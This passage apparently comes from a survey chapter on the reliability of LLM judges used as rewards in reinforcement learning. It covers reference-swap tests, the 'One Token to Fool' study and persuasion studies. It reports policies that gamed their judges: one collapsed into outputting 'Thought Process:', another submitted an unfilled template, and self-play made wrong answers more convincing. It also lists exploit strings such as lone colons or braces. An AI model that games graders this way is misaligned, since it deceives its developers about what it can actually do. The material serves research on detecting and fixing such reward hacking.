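Automatic rewrites cover only simple changes of form. To test checkers and judges on responses written by models, Yan and colleagues built VerifyBench, taking questions and reference answers from 41 existing sources. They drew 2,000 questions for each of four answer types (numbers, expressions, multiple choice and free text) and collected 176,000 responses from 22 models. Llama-3.3-70B provisionally judged the responses, and for each question the team kept two it had accepted and two it had rejected. People then labelled these, and an extra annotator settled disagreements. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response.

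For the harder set, 18 open models wrote about 1.45 million responses. Yan and colleagues selected responses on which five strong judges had split three to two, had people label 2,000 of them, and kept 1,000. Of those, 709 are wrong, which they attribute to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers.

Because of this imbalance, a program that rejects everything would score 70.9% on the hard set. The table combines results from Yan and colleagues with newer ones from Zhao and colleagues.

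| Checker or judge | VerifyBench | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting everything | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Exact match | 50.6% | 70.8% |
| math-verify | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 96.3% | 90.3% |
| AutoVerifier (GPT-5.4-Mini with added code rules) | 96.8% | 92.4% |

GPT-4o does very well on the ordinary set, but on the hard one it barely beats a judge that rejects every answer. The hard set also puts the five judges used to select it at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose only items that at least two of them got wrong. Those judges' average accuracy at selection therefore could not exceed 60%, and their scores on the hard set are not directly comparable with those of other judges.

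Many of the judges' mistakes were rejections of reworded correct answers, such as those that listed the right values in a different order or left an expression unsimplified. GPT-4o correctly judged 93% of responses overall, but 87% of the numerical responses with several values and 78% of those with equations.

Yan and colleagues also removed the references from the prompt. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and most other judges lost 5 to 18 points. The references clearly help, but without them a judge can still do far better than the 50% expected from guessing. Swapping the reference tests more directly how much the judge relies on it.

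### How the swaps worked

Lee and colleagues took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open and PopQA, which cover general knowledge, and from SciQ, which covers science. They added 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. In a **random swap**, they replaced the reference with another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, the reference for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. In a **plausible swap**, they used a believable mistake generated by GPT-5, such as that Iceland consists of glaciers rather than volcanoes. They kept only swaps that conflicted with the judges' knowledge, and checked the references and answers by hand.

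Thirteen judges then graded all four pairings of answer and reference. They were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, three Llama models and seven Qwen models, including two "thinking" versions trained to reason at length before answering. Lee and colleagues measured the gap between accuracy with the original references and accuracy with the swapped ones:

$$\text{RPAG} = \text{ACC}^{\text{original}} - \text{ACC}^{\text{swapped}}$$

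RPAG stands for reference-polarity accuracy gap. Each accuracy is an average over two cases, one where the judge should accept the answer that matches the reference and one where it should reject the answer that doesn't. A few imaginary judges, all with perfect factual knowledge, show what different RPAG values can mean.

| Rule the judge applies | Original reference | Swapped reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
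| Accept answers that match the reference | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Accept answers that match its memory | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Accept only answers that match both | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Accept answers that match either | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Reject everything | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A gap of zero is a good result only if both accuracies are high. A gap of 50 can occur because the judge wrongly rejects the matching answer or because it wrongly accepts the original answer, so the two accuracies need separate figures.

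### How far accuracy fell

With random swaps on NQ-Open, most judges did fairly well on three of the four pairings and badly on the fourth. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for each pairing.

| Judge | Original reference, matching answer | Original reference, other answer | Swapped reference, original answer | Swapped reference, matching answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 98.5% | 91.7% | 26.8% | 37.3 |
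| GPT-4.1 | 98.7% | 97.8% | 91.8% | 50.3% | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.4% | 95.7% | 74.1% | 54.3% | 33.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 97.5% | 98.8% | 94.9% | 54.1% | 23.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 99.7% | 96.4% | 70.7% | 96.2% | 14.6 |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 97.1% | 92.6% | 98.7% | 2.8 |

GPT-4o rejected almost three quarters of the answers that agreed with the reference it was given. It also rejected most of the true answers that disagreed with that reference, so it behaved much like the hypothetical judge that accepts an answer only if it is true and matches the reference.

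Accuracy fell most on the science questions. With random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ dropped from 98.5% to 49.8%. Since half the answers should pass, accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so J is about zero. If the swapped references defined what counts as correct, training on GPT-4o's verdicts would push the policy neither toward the reference nor away from it. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy dropped to 36.2%, which gives a J of about −0.28, so training on its verdicts would push the policy away from the reference.

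Plausible swaps affected the judges less than random swaps did. GPT-4o's gap was 8 to 22 points across the four datasets with plausible swaps, compared with 27 to 49 with random ones. Some judges also made different kinds of errors. On SciQ, Qwen-2.5-72B accepted 97.3% of the answers that matched a plausible swapped reference but rejected only 40.8% of the original answers. It came close to accepting any answer that matched either the reference or its memory.

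Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably better. On NQ-Open, Qwen-2.5-32B had a gap of 30.4 points, against 23.7 for the 7-billion-parameter version. Training for long reasoning seems to matter more. The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B had a gap of 7.2 points on NQ-Open, against 28.9 for the ordinary version, and GPT-5's gap never exceeded 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's tendency to treat the failure as a fixed limitation of LLM judges.

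### Why judges overrule the reference

To test whether the conflict with memory causes the failures, Lee and colleagues asked each judge the questions directly. Where the judge's answer differed from the original reference, they used that answer as the swapped reference. The gap on NQ-Open nearly vanished. The judges could evidently follow the grading instructions with a swapped reference, as long as it agreed with their own answer. The result also counts against answer length as the cause. The researchers' prompts asked for two to five sentences for the original answers but only one for the swapped answers, so a bias against short answers should have left a gap here too.

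This explanation is slightly incomplete. In this version of the test, the original reference contradicts the judge's own answer. If any contradiction were enough to make a judge overrule the reference, accuracy should have dropped with the original references, and the gap should have been clearly negative. This likely didn't happen because the judge was unsure on these questions, or because both answers were defensible. In one example, the original reference for the separation of church and state was "separationism" and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism".

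The other results also suggest that judges overrule a reference only when it is very implausible given what they have learned. Plausible swaps contradicted the judges' knowledge too, but produced smaller gaps. Famous names produced larger gaps than obscure ones. Naming Dwayne Johnson as the lead in *The Elephant Man* conflicts with much more of what a model has learned than naming an unknown actor does. On FreshQA, the gap was large for facts that never change and small for facts that change quickly.

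### Whether prompting helped

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt, all with GPT-4o. The most direct one warned the judge that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and told it to use only the reference. This cut the gap with random swaps from 37.3 to 22.5 points on NQ-Open and from 48.7 to 34.1 on SciQ, but made little difference with plausible swaps. Showing the judge worked examples of swapped references had mixed effects.

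Asking GPT-4o to reason before its verdict reduced the gap for plausible swaps on all four datasets, including a drop from 10.9 to 2.3 points on PopQA. But for random swaps, the gap grew on three datasets and reached 66.2 points on SciQ. Taking a majority vote over several such verdicts gave similar results. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had used outside knowledge in its written reasoning to override the reference. In the *Jungle Book* case, GPT-4o noted that the reference was incorrect and failed the answer for repeating it. So the thinking models' good results don't mean that asking an ordinary judge to reason step by step will fix it.

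### Failure or safeguard

A judge fails when it overrules a reference that defines what is correct, such as one stating a fact that has changed since the judge was trained. But references can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite findings of errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of marked reasoning steps. A judge that detects such errors could keep the policy from learning them.

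Which effect is larger depends on whether the judge or the reference is more reliable. Suppose 5% of references are wrong and the judge is independently wrong about 20% of questions. The judge is right and the reference wrong on 4% of questions (0.05 × 0.8), while the judge is wrong and the reference right on 19% (0.95 × 0.2). Overruling the reference would then hurt almost five times as often as it helps. If the judge is wrong about only 1% of questions, the two figures become 4.95% and 0.95%, and overruling helps about five times as often as it hurts.

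This calculation assumes that the judge replaces a wrong reference with the truth, which GPT-4o mostly did not do. With random swaps on NQ-Open, it accepted the true answer 8.3% of the time and the false answer that matched the reference 26.8% of the time. Plausible swaps better imitate the mistakes a dataset is likely to contain, and with those GPT-4o accepted the true answer 3.4% of the time and the false one 71.2% of the time. Its resistance to absurd references therefore offers little protection against believable errors. To catch such errors, a developer can have the judge grade each answer with and without the reference, and ask a person to check the references where the two verdicts conflict. The reward can still follow the reference.

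### What a swap test can settle

A swap test shows whether the verdict depends on the reference. It can't establish that the references are right, because any reference supplied in the test counts as correct.

The size of the gap doesn't predict the damage in training either. Lee and colleagues selected questions on which the swapped reference conflicts with the judge's knowledge, but in a real dataset references usually agree with what the judge knows. If 5% of the references conflict and accuracy drops by 37 points on those questions, overall accuracy falls by less than 2 points. That loss would be easy to overlook, but it would all be on questions where the reference and judge disagree, including any new facts the developer added the references to teach. Lee and colleagues tested only short factual questions and did not train a policy, so the effect on worked solutions and long demonstrations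 is still unknown.

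## Empty and meaningless answers given to LLM judges

Many reference-based judges accept responses that contain no answer, even though these should be the easiest to reject because there is nothing to compare with the reference. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe how they noticed the problem when one of their training runs collapsed, and then tested how common it was.

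### A training run that collapsed

The team was training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as a judge that answered yes or no. They used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm related to GRPO, with four rollouts per question.

Early in the run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and stayed that short. The policy's KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far its word probabilities have moved, rose steeply even though the reward included a small penalty on it.

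After training, the researchers gave the policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Thirteen openers of this kind, including these two, made up more than 99% of the output. The judge accepted about 90% of these answers, so its acceptance rate wrongly suggested that training had produced an excellent model.

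If the judge marks real attempts accurately, a policy has to answer about nine in ten questions correctly to earn as much reward as this one earned with a two-word opener. The opener was probably easy to find, because language models often begin a solution with such a phrase and the policy only had to stop after the first line. This was a single run, but Gupta and Joshi list other policies that collapsed while training against judges, including some that ended up writing nothing.

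### Ten answers without content

Zhao and colleagues chose ten responses that answer no question to test whether other judges had the same weakness. Four are single characters: a space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six are "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words for "solution".

They submitted each of the ten responses to every question in five test sets: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (harder high-school problems), AIME (competition problems from 1983 to 2024), NaturalReasoning (open-domain questions), and the multi-subject set from *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. The sets hold 18,252 questions in total, so each judge gave 182,520 verdicts, and every acceptance is a false positive.

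The judges always received the reference, and general-purpose models also received the question. Their prompt instructed them to compare only the final answer with the reference, and to reply no if the solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. A judge that accepted a colon as an answer therefore also failed to follow its prompt.

The table gives false positive rates for four of the general-purpose judges. "Average" is the mean over the ten responses, and "worst" is the highest rate for any one response.

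| Judge | Multi-subject set, average | Multi-subject set, worst | All five sets, average | All five sets, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% | 12.4% | 57.7% |

Claude 4 accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the MATH questions, and o1 accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 37.3% of the GSM8K questions. Both models look almost safe on the multi-subject set, so a developer who had tested them only on that set would have missed these problems.

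A judge's highest acceptance rate for these answers matters more for training than its average, because a policy can repeat whichever response works. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to compare answers with references, had an overall average of 9.7%. It accepted a full stop on at most 1.3% of the questions in any set, but on AIME it accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time.

Huang and colleagues found similar failures in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that simple patterns fooled generative verifiers, which write out a verdict, in up to 77.9% of cases. Discriminative verifiers, which classify an answer without generating text, stayed robust.

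### Judges from 2026

The judges in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so their error rates may not match those of current models. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested two newer judges on 471 problems, using the same prompt and settings as in GRPO training.

Qwen3.8-27B accepted only two of the test strings, "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems and "True" on 0.4%. Even if a policy wrote such strings in 4.4% of its answers, the highest share measured on hard problems, the researchers expected fewer than 0.17 rewarded responses per training step. They considered this too few to justify a training run against that judge.

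Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on only 3.2% of the problems, but it accepted a lone opening brace, "{", on 84.7%. A test that used only "Thought process:", the most famous opener, would have passed both judges. Results from two open models in one family are little evidence about the largest proprietary judges of 2026, but the 84.7% acceptance rate shows that the weakness has not disappeared.

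### Size and ordinary accuracy

Zhao and colleagues ran their test on seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and found that larger judges did not consistently accept fewer empty answers. The smallest model accepted the fewest, but it was useless as a judge. Its agreement with human graders was 0.10 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. False positives rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, were low at 7 and 14 billion, and climbed again at 32 and 72 billion.

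The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with people better than the 7-billion one did on ordinary answers (a kappa of 0.88 against 0.80), but it accepted empty answers about five times as often (66.8% against 12.6%). A developer who chose between them by their agreement with people on ordinary answers would have picked the one that caused the collapse. The pattern may be specific to Qwen, since the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3 accepted empty answers at similarly high rates, 76.9% and 80.6%.

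The researchers offer a conjecture to explain the Qwen pattern. The smallest model may compare the texts literally and so reject anything that looks different. Models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters may detect a rough similarity in meaning without being able to check the details, while those of 7 and 14 billion may be able to do both. The largest models may solve the question themselves, compare their own solution with the reference, and accept the answer if the two match, even though the policy has contributed nothing. The researchers had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this, but rarely saw it in other models.

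### What happens without the question

A judge can't solve a question that it doesn't see. The researchers therefore removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the reference. Average false positive rates for Qwen2.5-72B fell on all five sets:

| Test set | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% |
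| Multi-subject | 51.4% | 4.9% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% |

The first four rows fit the idea that the judge was solving the questions. The last row doesn't fit well, because half of the empty answers still passed when the judge had no question to solve. Something else must also help empty answers pass, at least on open-domain questions with longer references.

The layout of the prompt may also contribute to the failures, but it can't explain those on GSM8K by itself. The reference comes directly after the response, so when the response is only a heading such as "Solution", the judge could mistake the reference for the policy's answer. The shorter prompt keeps the same order, yet Qwen2.5-72B accepted none of the empty answers on GSM8K when given that prompt.

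Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out of the judge's prompt when the task is mathematics. They advise caution for other tasks, because a judge often needs the question to decide whether two free-text answers mean the same thing. A judge can also need the question in mathematics, as in the earlier example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π. The researchers tested the shorter prompt only on empty answers, so its effect on the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is unknown.

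### Step-by-step judging and majority votes

Asking a judge to reason before its verdict, and taking a majority of several verdicts, are common ways to make judging more reliable. The researchers tried both together, with five reasoned verdicts per answer. On the three mathematics sets, average false positive rates changed as follows:

| Judge | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, reasoned | MATH, direct | MATH, reasoned | AIME, direct | AIME, reasoned |
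|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 87.6% | 22.1% | 51.6% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 95.5% | 78.7% | 81.0% | 54.0% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1% | 77.9% | 85.6% | 42.5% | 82.0% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4% | 96.7% | 87.7% | 82.8% | 89.1% | 57.4% |

Reasoning and voting helped for some combinations of model and dataset but made others much worse. Qwen2.5-7B was one of the safer judges when it answered directly, but became one of the worst on school arithmetic when it used reasoning and voting. On the multi-subject set, they cut Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate from 51.4% to 5.3% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 9.0% to 34.6%.

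The reasoned columns offer some support for the self-solving conjecture. For all four judges, the rate falls from GSM8K to MATH and again from MATH to AIME, as the questions get harder. One would expect this if a judge accepts an empty answer after working out the right one itself. Qwen2.5-7B gained the most false positives on the easy questions and almost none on the hardest. The evidence is indirect, because the comparison doesn't show whether a judge had solved the particular questions on which it was fooled. Self-solving would, however, be consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's written reasoning drew on outside knowledge.

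The direct columns are harder to explain by self-solving. Llama-3-70B accepted slightly more empty answers on AIME than on GSM8K, although AIME problems are much harder. The rate for Claude 4, the model the researchers had seen solving questions itself, rose from 4.7% on GSM8K to 28.2% on AIME. Self-solving is therefore a plausible cause for some judges under some prompts, but probably not the only one.

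A judge may also fill in the missing answer from the reference. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a model trained to propose scientific ideas learned to submit an unfilled template with the words "your answer here". The judge's reference was the abstract of the real paper. By the researchers' account, the judge filled in the missing idea itself, found that it matched the abstract, and gave full marks. This is their interpretation of the transcripts, and they did not run an experiment to rule out other causes.

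Voting reduces errors only when they occur in a minority of verdicts, and it reinforces errors that occur in most of them. If a judge accepts a colon as an answer in 20% of independent verdicts on a question, a majority of five accepts it about 6% of the time. If the judge accepts it in 80% of verdicts, the majority accepts it about 94% of the time. Zhao and colleagues changed the reasoning and the voting at once, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

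### Training a judge to reject openers

To fix this, the researchers propose training the judge on many empty answers labelled with the correct verdict. They started with the training data of *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, which has 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference, a response and a verdict. They drew 20,000 of its questions and had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average", and labelled it wrong.

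Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined 180,000 examples produced a judge called Master-RM. A later version of the work added a 32-billion-parameter model. The added examples included none of the ten test responses and nothing resembling a lone punctuation mark.

| Judge | Average over all five sets | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before fine-tuning | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| After the original 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
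| Master-RM-7B, with the 20,000 added | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Master-RM-32B, with the 20,000 added | 0.8% | 5.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the original examples. Fine-tuning on ordinary verdicts alone reduced the average from 12.6% to 1.1%, even though those verdicts came from Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that had failed in the collapsed run. Adding the truncated answers removed most of the remainder, which was nearly all on NaturalReasoning, where the average fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

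A judge can also accept fewer meaningless answers by rejecting more answers of every kind, so the researchers checked its accuracy on ordinary answers. Five of them marked 500 responses by hand and took the majority verdict as correct. Master-RM-7B's agreement with these verdicts, measured by kappa, was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the judge trained without the added examples. Master-RM-7B scored 94.5% on VerifyBench and 84.4% on its hard set, while the other judge scored 95.0% and 82.5%. These results show no sign of a general bias towards rejection. The VerifyBench scores are best compared only with each other, since the same paper gives GPT-4o 84.3% on the hard set, while Yan and colleagues reported 72.6%.

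As Gupta and Joshi point out, Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired judge, Master-RM, only offline. They did not repeat the collapsed run with Master-RM in place of Qwen2.5-72B, which would have been the natural test. They also acknowledge that they did not test phrases that announce a check or a change of approach in the middle or at the end of a solution.

### A minimum requirement for a reward

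The harm from a given false positive rate depends on how good the policy is. Roughly, an empty answer earns more reward than a real attempt when the judge accepts it more often than the policy answers correctly. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 53.6% of GSM8K questions, but a policy that solves 90% of them is unlikely to learn to give that answer. Its 15.3% rate on AIME could be more harmful, because a weak policy may solve fewer problems than that. In *Debate as Reward*, the average reward stayed near zero for six epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to almost 1 by the eleventh as the policy settled on the template.

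Policies improve unevenly, and some training questions will always be too hard for them, so a developer can't count on honest answers to score higher than empty ones. A judge that regularly accepts an empty answer is unfit to use as a reward. The probe needs no human labels, but it should use the exact prompt and settings planned for training, questions from each subject, and several kinds of empty response. The developer should then look at the worst result.

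This test is easy to pass, since even a program that rejects every answer would pass it. Master-RM-7B almost never accepts an empty answer, yet it misjudges 15.6% of the responses in VerifyBench's hard set. Those responses are real attempts at the questions, and a fluent wrong answer contains far more that could persuade a judge than an answer consisting only of a colon.

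## Confident wrong answers and persuasive reasoning given to LLM judges

A fluent wrong answer, unlike a lone colon, gives the judge reasons to accept it. Researchers measure how much those reasons matter by keeping a wrong answer fixed and changing only the text around it, for example by adding an explanation or a claim that an expert approved the answer. Any rise in acceptance must then come from the added text. A careful test also includes a control version with irrelevant text of similar length.

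Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, inserted persuasive appeals into wrong mathematics solutions. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, added explanations to answers about images. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, instead trained a policy until its wrong answers became more convincing. None of the judges in these studies saw a reference answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about reference-based rewards.

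### Seven kinds of appeal

Hwang and colleagues took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors in calculation, logic or notation. A judge then scored each solution from 0 to 5 for correctness, clarity, completeness and precision, first as written and then with one of seven kinds of persuasive appeal added.

The table covers four judges (Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) on six benchmarks, which makes 24 cases for each appeal.

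| Appeal | Typical claim | Cases with a higher score | Average rise in those cases | Average change in all 24 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The writer's effort deserves a fair return | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Consistency | The judge scored similar solutions highly before | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Identity | A logical model should agree with this reasoning | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | A mathematics expert checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
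| Flattery | An expert judge will see the logic | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | 93% of people agree | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | The writer did their best with few resources | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues report the average rise only for cases where the score rose. The last column averages all the percentage changes in their results, and by that measure two of the seven appeals lowered scores overall. Citing a majority lowered the scores GPT-4o gave on every benchmark, by 2.6% to 6.5%.

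Most of these effects are small. The average change for the consistency appeal is about 0.1 points on the five-point scale, and the largest rise among these judges was GPT-3.5 Turbo's, from 3.88 to 4.19. Even a difference of 0.1 can matter in GRPO, though, when the rollouts otherwise score alike. The scores before any appeal are a bigger concern. GPT-4o gave the wrong solutions average scores between 2.58 and 3.29, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them between 3.88 and 4.40. A wrong solution can earn some points for clarity under this prompt, but a policy trained on these scores would receive much of the reward without solving the problem.

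Combining appeals had a larger effect. Appeals to consistency and identity together raised the scores Qwen2.5-14B gave by 5.8% to 10.6%. Telling this judge to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of only some appeals. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to increase the effect.

Hwang and colleagues did not test the effect of adding a neutral sentence, so part of each score change may come from the extra text itself. They also scored only wrong solutions. If an appeal raises the scores of correct solutions by the same amount, the judge gives higher scores overall but distinguishes correct from wrong solutions as well as before.

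### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Cai and colleagues tested both kinds of answer using 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause false descriptions. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Fourteen judges saw the image, the question and the answer, with or without about 80 to 100 words of accompanying text.

The text was a plain justification, the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini wrote along with its answer, or a version rewritten with one of 41 persuasion techniques. One control used generic phrases about careful examination, and the other used an explanation from a different question. The table's last column gives J, which here equals the share of wrong answers rejected minus the share of correct answers rejected.

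| Text added to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.19 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.17 |
| Reasoning written with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.17 |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.17 |
| Generic phrases | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.20 |
| Explanation of another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.21 |

A plain justification had as much effect as deliberate persuasion. Cai and colleagues also had three language models rate how much persuasive rhetoric each technique produced, and the ratings did not correlate with the drop in rejections. This may help explain why the appeals in the mathematics study had such small effects, since those solutions already contained a full line of reasoning.

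The generic phrases made judges slightly stricter, so extra text alone can't explain the result. The explanation has to support the particular answer. Judges also accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when a generic phrase was added.

Knowing the right answer only partly protected judges from accepting wrong ones. On a separate set of 70 easy questions, the judges answered correctly 93% of the time when asked directly. They rejected 84% of the deliberately wrong answers when these came without an explanation and 77% when they came with a persuasive one.

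There were large differences between models that the averages don't show. The eight open models rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often when the answers came with an explanation, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected them more often.

### Weaker discrimination or greater leniency

Judges rejected fewer wrong answers when they saw explanations, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate two possible causes: a weaker ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones and a greater willingness to accept any answer.

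The theory assumes that a judge places every answer on a scale of apparent correctness and accepts those above a threshold. Wrong and correct answers form two bell curves of equal width on this scale. Let w be the share of wrong answers rejected and k the share of correct answers rejected. Then

$$d' = z(w) - z(k), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(w) + z(k)]$$

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and smaller shares give negative values. The discrimination measure d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a lower c means a more lenient judge.

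The results of Qwen3-VL-8B illustrate the calculation.

| | w | k | z(w) | z(k) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.406 | 0.207 | −0.238 | −0.817 | 0.58 | −0.53 |
| Plain justification | 0.177 | 0.048 | −0.927 | −1.665 | 0.74 | −1.30 |

This judge's discrimination (d′) rose slightly, by 0.16, while its criterion (c) fell by 0.77. It rejected less than half as many wrong answers as before because it had become much more lenient. Across the 14 judges, a plain justification lowered c by 0.39 on average, a clear shift towards leniency. The change in d′ was +0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to +0.26, which is too wide to establish that discrimination stayed the same.

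A developer can partly correct for leniency by requiring a higher score before accepting an answer, but changing the cut-off can't restore lost discrimination between correct and wrong answers. Uncorrected leniency can still weaken training. For Qwen3-VL-8B, J falls from 0.20 to 0.13 even though d′ rises, because the judge now accepts most wrong answers as well as most correct ones.

The harm could be greater if only some rollouts include an explanation. On average, adding a plain justification raised the judges' acceptance of wrong answers from 57.6% to 70.3%, a gain of 12.7 points. Without an explanation, the judges accepted 76.7% of correct answers, 19.1 points above the rate for wrong answers. A policy could therefore gain about two thirds as much reward from justifying a wrong answer as from correcting it. This is a projection from the averages, since Cai and colleagues did not train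 a policy.

### Wrong answers shaped by self-play

Zhou trained a model using the model itself as the judge. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school arithmetic questions from GSM8K and then judged them without a reference. When it accepted some answers to a question and rejected others, Zhou paired an accepted answer with a rejected one and applied direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Zhou ran this cycle twice. The held-out evaluator was an exact-match check against the true answers.

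Zhou made the policy answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, to keep accuracy low and leave room for errors. On the 1,319 test questions, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, the judge might have become more lenient during training. Zhou checked this by having the original judge score answers to 128 questions. Its false positive rate still rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. They had also become shorter on average, which rules out a preference for longer answers as the cause. In a control run that rewarded exact matches with the true answer, the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed.

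The new errors also misled judges that had played no part in training.

| Judge | False positive rate before | After | J before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 0.651 | 0.906 | 0.313 | 0.059 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 | 0.270 | 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 | 0.207 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 | 0.377 | 0.165 |
| First three judges, unanimous acceptance required | 0.438 | 0.552 | 0.311 | 0.086 |

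Requiring all three judges to agree helped little. If their mistakes had been independent, they would all have accepted a wrong answer about 47% of the time (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). They did so 55% of the time, barely less often than Llama-3.1-8B alone. The table shows the mildest of three training runs. Across all three runs, the ensemble accepted wrong answers 65% of the time on average.

Using the ensemble as the reward raised its false positive rate from 41% to 73%, and raised that of Qwen3-14B, which was not part of the reward, from 56% to 85%. The policy had learned errors that several judges accepted.

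When Zhou repeated the self-play with another policy, Gemma-3-12B, the acceptance rate rose clearly in three of five runs and stayed roughly level in the other two. Selection can have the same effect without any training. For each coding problem, Zhou picked a program that the judge accepted, if there was one, from 16 candidates. Compared with taking a single candidate, this widened the gap between acceptance and success from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of selected programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

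### The bound of one minus accuracy

Zhou explains why the gap was so large with a short calculation. Let a be the policy's accuracy and p the share of its answers that the judge accepts. The accepted answers consist of correct ones that the judge did not reject and wrong ones that it let through:

$$p = a\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-a)\,\text{FPR}$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the amount by which the judge overstates it:

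$$p - a = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR} \;\le\; 1-a$$

The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy is largest when the judge accepts everything. For a policy with 20% accuracy, the gap can be at most 80 percentage points, and Zhou measured 74. When the policy could reason at length, it started from 84% accuracy on a related test set, so the gap could be at most 16 points, and the measured gap was 9.

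The bound can't fail for any given set of answers, because an acceptance rate can't exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiments are informative because they show how close training comes to the maximum. A gap can be small even when the judge is unreliable. In the run with an 84% starting accuracy, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but there were fewer of them to accept.

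The result matters less for a policy that already solves most of its training questions, because its measured success can't be much higher than its real success. The risk of a large overestimate is greatest on hard questions, where a developer also has the most reason to want training to work.

### Answering before judging

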